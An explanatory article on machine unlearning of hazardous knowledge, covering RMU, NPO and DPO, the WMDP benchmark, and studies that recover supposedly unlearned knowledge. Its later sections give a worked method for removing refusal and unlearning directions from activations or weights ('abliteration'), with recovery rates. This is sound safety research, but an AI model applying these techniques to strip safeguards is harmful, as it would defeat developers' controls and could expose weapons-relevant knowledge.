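# How removing activation directions and harmless fine-tuning restore hazardous knowledge that was supposedly unlearned

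## What refusal training and unlearning are meant to do

Machine unlearning edits a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. In safety research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the target is usually hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Models acquire it because developers train them on enormous quantities of internet text and can't filter out everything dangerous beforehand. Developers have mostly responded by training models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, a group of researchers proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard that would remove the knowledge itself. Other researchers have since recovered much of that knowledge with two methods that take little compute and were already known to disable refusals: deleting a direction from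 the model's internal activity, and briefly training the model on harmless text.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model passes text through a series of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer does this computation. Most unlearning research uses models with several billion weights. Training sets the weights, and they don't change in response to what a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output, so they differ from text to text. For each token, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, so what one layer writes can affect all later layers.

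A model's knowledge is stored in its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as distributed over many weights and entangled with other knowledge. An engineer can't look up and delete what a model knows about a given virus, as they could with a database record, so most unlearning methods train the model further.

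Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer trainable numbers than the matrix itself. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which holds about 16.8 million weights, a correction of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

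### Refusal training

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. For a hazardous question, the preferred answer is a refusal.

Refusal training does not require removing the knowledge itself. A reply in the discussion under Arditi and Chughtai's informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) compares refusal to a classifier in front of the model. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the model refuses, but if a trick changes that label, the model can still use the underlying capability. Users began finding such tricks, known as jailbreaks, soon after ChatGPT came out. The same reply describes unlearning as an attempt to interfere with the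 capability directly, so that getting past the classifier would not help an attacker.

### Unlearning

The idea of unlearning comes from privacy law. European data protection rules let people demand the erasure of their personal data, so a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to remove the data's influence from the model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of unlearning for language models, describes the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so practical methods only approximate this result.

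Unlearning methods usually use two collections of text, a forget set containing the knowledge to be removed and a retain set containing knowledge to preserve. Training tries to disrupt the model on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that most of the later attacks target. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. Their forget set for biology consisted of research papers that they had also used as source material for their test questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages on offensive hacking from GitHub. They also assembled retain sets of general biology and general computing text, but did not use them. RMU worked better with ordinary Wikipedia text, since material too close to the forget set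 could make the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

A model retrained without the data to be forgotten is a less precise standard for hazardous knowledge than for private data. One person's medical file is a definite set of documents, whereas a forget set about dangerous biology is only a sample from a domain. Li and colleagues wanted a method that would generalise from the sample to the whole domain. The proper comparison would therefore be a model trained without any text that teaches the domain, but where the domain ends is a matter of judgement.

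### WMDP and MMLU

The usual measure of success is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public list of questions about building weapons would be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested a model before and after unlearning on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions.

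Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. A model that would refuse if asked to write an answer therefore still gets a score, so the benchmark can detect some knowledge that refusal training hides.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. When the benchmark launched, TIME gave the example of GPT-4, which scored 82% on the biology questions even though research at the time suggested that it helped a would-be bioterrorist no more than the internet did. Inferring from a low score that a model lacks the knowledge is reasonable if nobody has trained it to score low. The inference is much weaker after unlearning, because the score also falls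 if the knowledge is still in the model but is kept from reaching the output.

A method that made the model guess at every question would also lower its WMDP accuracy to chance. Researchers therefore run a second test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, American history and law. A large drop in the MMLU score means the unlearning has damaged the model's other abilities.

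### Suppression, removal and the gap recovered

Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but does not appear in the model's outputs, while removed knowledge is no longer in the weights. The outputs can look identical in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by intervening on the model and checking whether the knowledge returns.

Researchers disagree about how much an intervention may do to a model before it stops being a fair test of unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that fine-tuning, probing and every other strategy fail to recover the information. Taken literally, no model could meet this standard, since anyone can fine-tune a model on virology papers and teach it the subject again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), count only recoveries that leave the weights alone or change them with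 data almost unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. Knowledge recovered under those conditions must have been in the model already. Shankar and colleagues place a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal representations but can still be partly recovered.

The size of a recovery is easiest to compare as a share of what unlearning took away:

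gap recovered = (score after intervention − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Łucki and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with about seven billion weights, on WMDP biology. It scored 64.4% originally and 29.9% after RMU. When they deleted the 0.9% of weights they had identified as responsible for the drop, the score rose to 54.0%. This recovered 24.1 of the 34.5 percentage points lost, or about 70%.

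A result of 100% means that the score has returned to its level before unlearning, while zero means only that this particular intervention recovered nothing. The measure is noisier when the original score left little for unlearning to remove. Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2% and its biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. One percentage point is therefore about 6% of the gap in cybersecurity, but only about 3% in biology. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on the biology questions for this reason. All three scores should come from the same study, because small differences in testing shift them.

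### The claims of 2024

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose researchers developed the method, made the boldest claim. Its web announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, which has the same title as the paper, says existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge or refuse to provide it. It says unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether" and that even jailbreaking fails to extract any. The announcement concerns an earlier version of the method, called CUT, which the researchers soon simplified into RMU.

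The main evidence was a steep fall in WMDP scores with little change in MMLU. Li and colleagues reported these results for three open models of the time, in per cent before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

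Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr, either leaving most of the WMDP score intact or greatly lowering the MMLU score. But RMU also did some damage that the overall MMLU scores don't show. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology questions, about what random guessing would get, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU unlearned too much.

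They also looked for knowledge that the answers might not reveal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaking prompts, but on just one question from each field. The search had broken the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took the probe result as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. That seems too strong, because the weights could still hold the answer even if the disrupted network's activations do not carry it in a simple form.

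Elsewhere the paper is more cautious than the announcement. It says that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because the method alters only three layers, and reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set restored its performance. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from the time of the launch, also says that fine-tuning can recover the knowledge, and presents unlearning as a further layer of defence alongside refusals. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told TIME that he hoped unlearning would become ubiquitous in future models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the magazine that a question-and-answer test might not show whether the information was really gone from the underlying model.

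By 2025, at least one review classed RMU as a way to control a model's behaviour rather than to remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues group unlearning methods by their aim, and they put RMU among those that may leave the knowledge in the model.

### Who the attacker is

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what an attacker can access. A user of a closed model can only send prompts and read the answers, perhaps with token probabilities. Against this user, suppression that held up under every prompt would protect as well as removing the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggested that providers serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users who need the knowledge for their work, such as virologists and security professionals.

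A customer of a fine-tuning service has more power. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result. The customer never sees the weights but can change them through this training, and so can undo refusal training. Li and colleagues propose that the provider apply unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model and before it goes into service. This requires a separate unlearning run for every customer's model.

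Once someone has downloaded open weights, the developer can no longer make the last change to that copy of the model. The person can fine-tune it on any data and read or alter its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues thought unlearning before release would still keep people from misusing an unmodified open model, but they said it does not address relearning.

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a defence for closed models, including those offered with fine-tuning services. One of them confirmed this in a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's note, writing that the paper had focused mostly on attackers who fine-tune through a provider. Łucki and colleagues assume full access to the weights, and acknowledge that this is more than RMU's designers had assumed. They argue that such access shows whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and that capable open models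 make the scenario increasingly relevant. An attack that recovers the knowledge this way counts directly against the claim that it is gone, but does not by itself defeat the defence proposed for closed models.

The two interventions also differ in who can use them. Deleting a direction requires control over the activations or the weights, which in practice means having the weights. Even a customer of a fine-tuning service can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on harmless examples, unless the provider applies unlearning again afterwards.

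## How unlearning methods change the network

Whether removing an activation direction or fine-tuning on harmless text can bring knowledge back depends on how unlearning changed the network. Most unlearning methods differ mainly in their loss, a number computed from the model's behaviour on the training texts. Training adjusts the weights to lower this number, but the loss doesn't specify how the network must change internally. Researchers therefore measure the model after training to find out how it changed.

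### The two losses of RMU

CUT, the earlier version of RMU, pushed the activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. In later experiments, Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it increased the norm (length) of the activation vectors, and that the particular direction hardly mattered. They replaced it with a random direction and lost no performance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports RMU runs on two 7B models in which the target was a vector associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned and also did better on a test of truthful answers, so the direction can have side effects even if unlearning doesn't depend on it.

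RMU training uses two copies of the model, a frozen original and a copy whose weights change. Before training starts, the program draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout. Multiplying u by a fixed number c gives the target, c·u. Write a for a token's activation in the original model, after some chosen layer, and a′ for the same activation in the updated copy. The losses are then:

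forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖a′ − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖a′ − a‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars denote a vector's length, so both losses are squared distances. The factor α weights the retain loss. The forget loss falls as the activations on hazardous text approach c·u, whatever the text's topic. The retain loss is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical, and rises if training changes the activations on ordinary text.

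Li and colleagues compute both losses after a single layer and update weights only in that layer and the two before it. For Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, they chose layer 7, so training changes layers 5, 6 and 7 and leaves the other 29 unchanged. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Within the three layers, RMU trains only the MLPs, on the grounds that they encode the model's knowledge. By the same reasoning, the MLPs in the other 29 layers should still encode whatever they did before.

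The forget loss combines two effects, which Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, separate algebraically. If ā is the average activation over the hazardous tokens, then:

forget loss = ‖ā − c·u‖² + average of ‖a′ − ā‖²

The left-hand term falls when the activations move towards the target as a group, and the right-hand term falls when they become more alike. Shkabrii and colleagues show what complete success would mean using an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother designed games. If every activation reached c·u, the later layers would receive the same vector for both parents, so the model would have to give both the same occupation or give no occupation for either.

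But a network can greatly lower the left-hand term by adding one large vector to the activation of every hazardous token. This moves the activations to the target as a group without changing the differences between them. A variant of RMU in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) builds this solution into its target, which is the original activation plus a random vector. A model that met this target exactly would still compute the original activation.

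Both versions compute the loss at the chosen layer, so it does not depend on what the later layers could do with an undisturbed activation. A model could therefore reach a low forget loss by detecting hazardous text and adding a large vector to the residual stream, while keeping all the knowledge in its later layers.

### What RMU does on hazardous text

Measurements on models trained with RMU suggest that this is roughly what happens. Li and colleagues tracked the activations of Yi-34B during training. After about 200 steps, the activation norm rose sharply on hazardous text but stayed close to the original model's on general biology and computing text.

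Arditi and Chughtai ran a few hazardous prompts through the unlearned Zephyr model and the original, and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its losses. The activation norm jumped at the same point. Arditi and Chughtai called the added vector "junk" that floods the residual stream. When they gave the unlearned model instructions about hazardous biology or software exploits, it replied with line breaks and disconnected words.

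Li and colleagues say their experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations with a large norm. This is probably because each layer of such a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it. If the junk is ten times as long as the original activation, rescaling leaves the original at about a tenth of its usual size. The information is still there, but the later layers weren't trained to use it at that scale.

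The disturbance also starts at a clear point in a text. Łucki and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations of the tokens in a multiple-choice question about microbes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The activations after layer 7 looked unremarkable until "vir", the first piece of the word "virulence". From there on, all but a few of the tokens had similarities above 0.8 with one another. The original model showed no such change. Łucki and colleagues compare this to a step function, because every token after a hazardous term carries the noise.

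The noise probably persists because the forget loss covers every token of a hazardous document, including common words. The network can't lower this loss much by responding to technical terms alone, so it has to use the context as well. Attention gives each token information about earlier words but not later ones, which is why the tokens before "vir" have no noise.

This detector is crude, and harmless questions can trigger it. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines was producing nonsense. Similar questions about viruses and pathogens had the same effect. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which a mildly suspicious word in the question leads to more such words in the answer, each of which adds more noise. The retain set does little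 to prevent this, since general Wikipedia text contains few conversations about infection.

Łucki and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions had moved. They had the original Zephyr write short continuations of the WMDP biology questions, then computed the perplexity of these continuations under both the original and the RMU model. Perplexity is higher when a model rates a text as less probable. It was about 1,600 times as high under the RMU model, so someone who saw only these outputs might well conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of the subject.

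However, a similarity of just over 0.8 between activations means that the tokens have become much more alike without becoming identical, so the collapse that would cut the later layers off from the text is incomplete. The similarities also fall again, to around 0.3 on average, as the later layers transform the vectors. Some of what distinguished one token from another has evidently survived layer 7. This measurement can't establish whether enough survives to answer a question, since two activations can differ in ways unrelated to the answer.

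### Whether RMU also repurposes neurons

RMU may change what individual neurons add to the residual stream, which would be a more lasting change than adding junk. Each of an MLP's thousands of neurons has two sets of weights. The input weights determine which activations make the neuron fire, and the output weights are the vector it then adds to the residual stream. Arditi and Chughtai noticed that the RMU code trains only the output weights, so a neuron in the three trained layers responds to the same patterns as before but may add a different vector.

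Deleting the junk direction restored only part of the model's WMDP score. To explain this, Arditi and Chughtai hypothesized that training repurposes the neurons that fire on hazardous text, shifting their outputs towards the junk direction, so the model loses whatever these neurons used to contribute on hazardous topics. Deleting the direction would not restore those contributions. Their preliminary experiments to test the idea more directly were inconclusive.

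Whether deleting the component along u can undo the "bending" depends on how training changed each neuron's output vector. If training only added a multiple of u, the deletion leaves the neuron's old output almost intact. If training also shrank or rotated the rest of the vector, no deletion can repair the damage to that neuron's contribution. The forget loss gives some reason to expect such damage, because its right-hand term falls when the activations of different tokens become more alike, and neurons that write token-specific information keep them apart. Still, any such damage is confined to the MLPs of three layers.

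### Gradient difference and NPO

Other unlearning methods work on the model's outputs. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct continuation, and ordinary training lowers it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rationale: the original training lowered the loss on these texts, so raising it should approximately undo that training. The reversal is loose because gradient ascent starts from the finished model, which has learned a great deal since it was first trained on any particular text. Its steps therefore need not retrace the original ones.

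Gradient difference adds a term to protect other abilities. In the notation of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), put into words, it is:

gradient difference loss = average prediction loss on the retain set − average prediction loss on the forget set

The loss falls if the model predicts the retain set better or the forget set worse. It has no lower limit, because −log p grows without bound as the probability p approaches zero. Reducing the probability of a hazardous answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by as much as reducing it from 100% to 1%, even though at 1% the model has practically stopped giving the answer.

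Zhang and colleagues trace a common failure of gradient ascent to this property. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Used alone, gradient ascent briefly made the model forget, but then the model's general performance dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. In a simplified model, they show that an example keeps changing the weights at full strength after the model has forgotten it, so the weights move ever further from their starting values.

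NPO is their remedy. For each answer in the forget set, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The ratio starts at 1. The loss is:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive constant. As r falls, the loss falls but can't go below zero, and the push weakens. With β = 1, an answer at its original probability gets the same push as under gradient ascent, while an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets about 2% of that push. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, earlier methods struggled when the model had to forget a tenth of the biographies, and versions of NPO were the first to give reasonable results when it had to forget half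 or more.

Both losses depend only on output probabilities. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the training texts have the same loss, even if one has lost the knowledge and the other computes the answer and then blocks it near the output. NPO is stable because the training pressure fades once the answer becomes improbable, but this may also help blocked knowledge survive in the weights. NPO could still remove knowledge as a side effect, because an output loss, unlike RMU, can change weights throughout the network, including those that store the facts. How much it removes has to be measured experimentally.

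### DPO as refusal training

Łucki and colleagues needed an example of ordinary refusal training to set beside the unlearning methods, and chose DPO. They set the correct answer to each hazardous question against a refusal. With r defined as before for each of the two answers, the loss comes to:

DPO loss = (1/β) × average of log(1 + (r of the correct answer / r of the refusal)^β)

Apart from a factor of two, this is the NPO loss with a refusal in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from DPO by dropping the preferred answer. A model trained with NPO therefore learns what not to produce but, unlike one trained with DPO, gets no example of what to produce instead.

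The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the correct answer, so it falls by the same amount whether the refusal becomes a hundred times more probable or the correct answer a hundred times less probable. A refusal that starts at one in a million can become a hundred times more probable while barely lowering the probability of the correct answer. So at least early in training, DPO need not make the model worse at the subject. Of the losses described here, it requires the least change to the model's knowledge, which makes it a useful baseline. If the same interventions recover as much knowledge from an unlearned model as from a DPO-trained one, unlearning had little advantage over DPO.

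### The comparison by Łucki and colleagues

Łucki and colleagues published their comparison in September 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later reviewed it. They protected Zephyr-7B with three methods, RMU, NPO and DPO. They used the RMU model released by that method's designers and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, with each method producing one model for biology and one for cybersecurity.

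DPO and NPO need questions and answers, but the WMDP forget and retain sets consist of papers and web pages. Łucki and colleagues therefore had a GPT-4 model write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each set. DPO trained the model to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct option when a question was hazardous. The harmless questions reversed this preference so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. NPO trained the model to suppress the correct answers to the hazardous questions. Plain NPO severely damaged the model in pilot runs, so they added a retain term like the one in gradient difference, computed on harmless questions and general conversations.

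All three methods brought the biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing (scores in per cent):

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 49.7 |

In cybersecurity the original score was 42.6%, and it fell to 27.7% with RMU, 32.7% with NPO and 33.5% with DPO.

Refusal training produced the lowest biology score, probably because of its training data, even though WMDP scoring can detect knowledge behind a refusal. Both DPO and NPO trained the model against the correct option on thousands of questions that used the benchmark's four-option format and were written from the same papers as the WMDP biology questions. RMU reached a similar score using only running text. A low score after DPO or NPO is therefore weaker evidence that the model has lost knowledge than the same score after RMU, because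 part of the drop may be a learned response to the test's format.

Early versions of the DPO model suppressed hazardous knowledge mainly in the prompt format used for training. Chat models normally receive each message wrapped in markers that show who is speaking, and Łucki and colleagues first trained a version only on questions with these markers. It scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with the markers and 46.8% without them. A version trained without markers scored 61.7% with them, almost as high as the original model. Both versions clearly still had the knowledge. For the final models, Łucki and colleagues included the markers in half of the examples. This closed most of the gap in scores, but there is no obvious reason why it would also have removed the knowledge.

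The methods also differ in how much they reduce the model's other abilities. The model's MMLU score fell by one point with RMU, six with NPO and more than eight with DPO. Unlearning biology with DPO also lowered the score in chemistry, although the forget set contained no chemistry collection. The DPO model scored only 28.6% on WMDP chemistry and the NPO model 37.0%, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 45.8% for Zephyr, both before and after RMU.

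These side effects complicate comparisons of how much knowledge comes back. The drops in biology scores are almost equal, at 34.5 points for RMU, 34.9 for NPO and 36.5 for DPO. But some of the drop for NPO and DPO may reflect general damage to the model, which lifting suppression would not repair. If less knowledge comes back after NPO than after RMU, NPO could have removed more of the hazardous knowledge, or it could only have damaged the whole model more. Łucki and colleagues also made only a limited search for good training settings, so their NPO and DPO models may not represent the best that either method can do.

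## Removing a direction from the activations

RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge largely by adding a vector to the residual stream, so removing that vector should restore at least some of the knowledge. When researchers began testing RMU in mid-2024, they already had a method for removing such vectors, which Arditi and colleagues had just used to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests.

### The refusal direction

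Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, for a direction that controls refusal. They used a method called difference in means. They ran two sets of instructions through each model, harmful ones that it would normally refuse and harmless ones that it would answer, and averaged the activations within each set. With both averages taken at the same layer and token position, the direction is:

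d = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

r = d / ‖d‖

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to single instructions, so d mostly reflects the difference between the two sets. Dividing d by its length gives r, which has a length of 1. Each combination of layer and token position yields its own candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates and kept one per model, looking for a direction whose deletion removed refusals but hardly changed replies to harmless instructions.

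Directional ablation deletes the component of an activation x that lies along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the component of x along r, and subtracting that component from x leaves a vector perpendicular to r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token.

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 5) on harmful instructions and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average x = (5, 5), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The component along r is therefore (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless average (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and subtracting (1.2, 1.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages always end up at the same point because they differed only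 along r. Later layers can no longer use this difference to decide whether to refuse.

Ablation deletes everything along r, including the 2 units that the harmless average had there, so it does not turn the harmful average into the harmless one. If the model uses this component for anything else, ablation damages that too.

### Making the deletion permanent

The residual stream is a sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers add to it. If none of these contributions has a component along r, the sum doesn't either. An attacker with the weights can therefore edit every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

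W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

This applies the projection to each column of W, so the matrix's output has no component along r. Constant terms that a layer adds need the same projection. The edited model gives the same outputs as the original model under ablation, but needs no extra step when it runs. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls the attack by its popular name, "abliteration".

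The equivalence holds only if r is the same at every layer. If each layer has its own direction, ablation after layer 10 also removes whatever earlier layers wrote along layer 10's direction. Projecting that direction out of layer 10's weights alone would leave those earlier contributions in place.

Deleting r sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions in all 13 models. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse even harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues also tested models with edited weights on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of the requests, but the edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 23%. Without its system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before every conversation), Llama-2 complied with 80%. MMLU scores barely changed, so the edit reduced refusals with little loss of general knowledge.

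### What the refusal direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named r for its effect on the model. They made no claim about which concept it represents, and it might represent harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later findings. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak kept it from refusing. In the same year, Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal depends on cone-shaped regions containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal.

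*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model is unable to help. Each kind had its own direction, though the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Some refusal components remained after ablation.

These results bear on how to test whether unlearning hides knowledge behind refusal. When deleting one refusal direction doesn't bring knowledge back, the result is informative only if the model has stopped refusing, because otherwise part of the refusal mechanism may have survived the deletion.

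### Finding an unlearning direction

A refusal direction comes from one model and separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. To find an unlearning direction, researchers usually run the same hazardous texts through the original and the unlearned model, then subtract one model's average activations from the other's. Since the texts are identical, their subject matter largely cancels out, leaving the average change in activations caused by unlearning.

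This comparison requires the original model, which a developer who unlearns before release does not have to publish. Łucki and colleagues assumed that the attacker has either the original or an equivalent model made by fine-tuning the protections away. They also tried to find the direction from the unlearned model alone, by subtracting its average activation on harmless text from its average on hazardous text. The result contains the vector that unlearning adds, but also whatever distinguishes virology from unrelated subjects, such as French history, in any language model. Removing it could therefore remove some of the model's knowledge of virology along with the suppression.

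An unlearning direction has no general reason to coincide with the refusal direction, and in RMU's case a match would be very unlikely. *Beyond Forgetting* contains a proof that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. By its formula, the chance that their cosine similarity is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr's residual stream. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely. That is not quite true of RMU, which draws every entry of its vector from between 0 and 1, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* notes. However, the difference would matter much only if the refusal direction leaned towards the all-positive region of the space.

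*Beyond Forgetting* trains models as RMU does, but deliberately replaces the random vector with a direction representing refusal, which allows control over how the unlearned models refuse. The paper does not present this as more secure unlearning, and acknowledges that its models remain open to attacks that recover the knowledge.

### Deleting RMU's direction

Arditi and Chughtai published the first attempt to undo RMU in this way in July 2024. They averaged the activations of the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version at the last token of hazardous prompts. This gave one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and they deleted both throughout the network. The activations returned to roughly their usual norms and again became similar to the original model's.

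With the junk gone, rescaling no longer shrinks the original activation, and the later layers receive input they can use.

The model also wrote coherent text again, but its answers still differed from the original's. The original model had answered one biology question with a fact, but the repaired model replied in fluent English that no such fact was known. On WMDP, deleting the direction recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that most of the drop in biology came from the junk RMU added, which was easy to remove, while the rest seemed to come from deeper unlearning that left knowledge inaccessible even after the deletion.

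Łucki and colleagues then recovered the rest of the biology score by calculating a separate direction for each layer and deleting it there. The RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original 64.4%, while its MMLU score stayed at 57%. With a single direction for all layers, they reported a biology score of 54.2%. In cybersecurity, the score rose from 27.7% to 41.6% with a direction per layer, closing 93% of the gap to the original score. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes one direction per layer as a larger "budget" for the attacker, and hence at least as strong as a single direction when both come from the same examples.

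RMU's design suggests why removing one direction was not enough. The forget loss is computed only from the output of layer 7, so what layers 5 and 6 add on hazardous text does not have to point along the random vector. Łucki and colleagues found that deleting the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 recovered all the knowledge, while deleting only the one at layer 7 raised accuracy to 56.7%, closing 78% of the gap with the original model. Most of the suppression evidently passes through layer 7, but some of it does not lie along that layer's direction.

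The biology score's return to its original level also weakens the case for deeper unlearning. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that the score depended on neurons that RMU had repurposed, which would have kept it below that level. RMU may still have altered some neurons, but WMDP accuracy in biology did not depend on any function they lost.

The ablation could not have taught the model the answers either. Within a layer, it deletes the same direction for all 1,273 questions, so it cannot supply a preference for B on one question and D on the next. The information that separates right from wrong options must come from the weights.

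### How precise the direction must be

Without the original model, the attack on RMU was less successful. Łucki and colleagues obtained 52.5% in biology when they used Wikipedia text for the harmless average and 54.6% when they used MMLU questions, closing 66% and 72% of the gap. The model's MMLU score also fell from 57.1% to 52.4% and 53.7% respectively, as expected if these directions contain ordinary subject knowledge as well as junk. In cybersecurity, the same approach gave 37.3% and 39.3%.

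A small error in the estimated direction can leave too much junk behind, because the junk is so long. If it is ten times as long as the original activation and the estimated direction is off by 5 degrees, the deletion leaves junk about 0.87 times as long as the original activation, so later layers still receive nearly as much noise as signal. A few unusual tokens can cause such errors. In Zephyr, the marker at the start of a text and the first line breaks have activations very far from all others, and Łucki and colleagues had to discard these outliers for the method to work.

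They also estimated the direction as the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. With this direction deleted, the RMU model scored 53.7% on biology questions that included the chat markers, but only 34.1% on questions without them. Had they tested only the second format, they might have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, since ablating a better estimate of the direction may recover it.

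### Unlearning without changing the weights

If deleting a direction can undo RMU, changing the activations should also be enough to produce RMU's effect. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged and redirects the activations away from the targeted knowledge while the model runs. This lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

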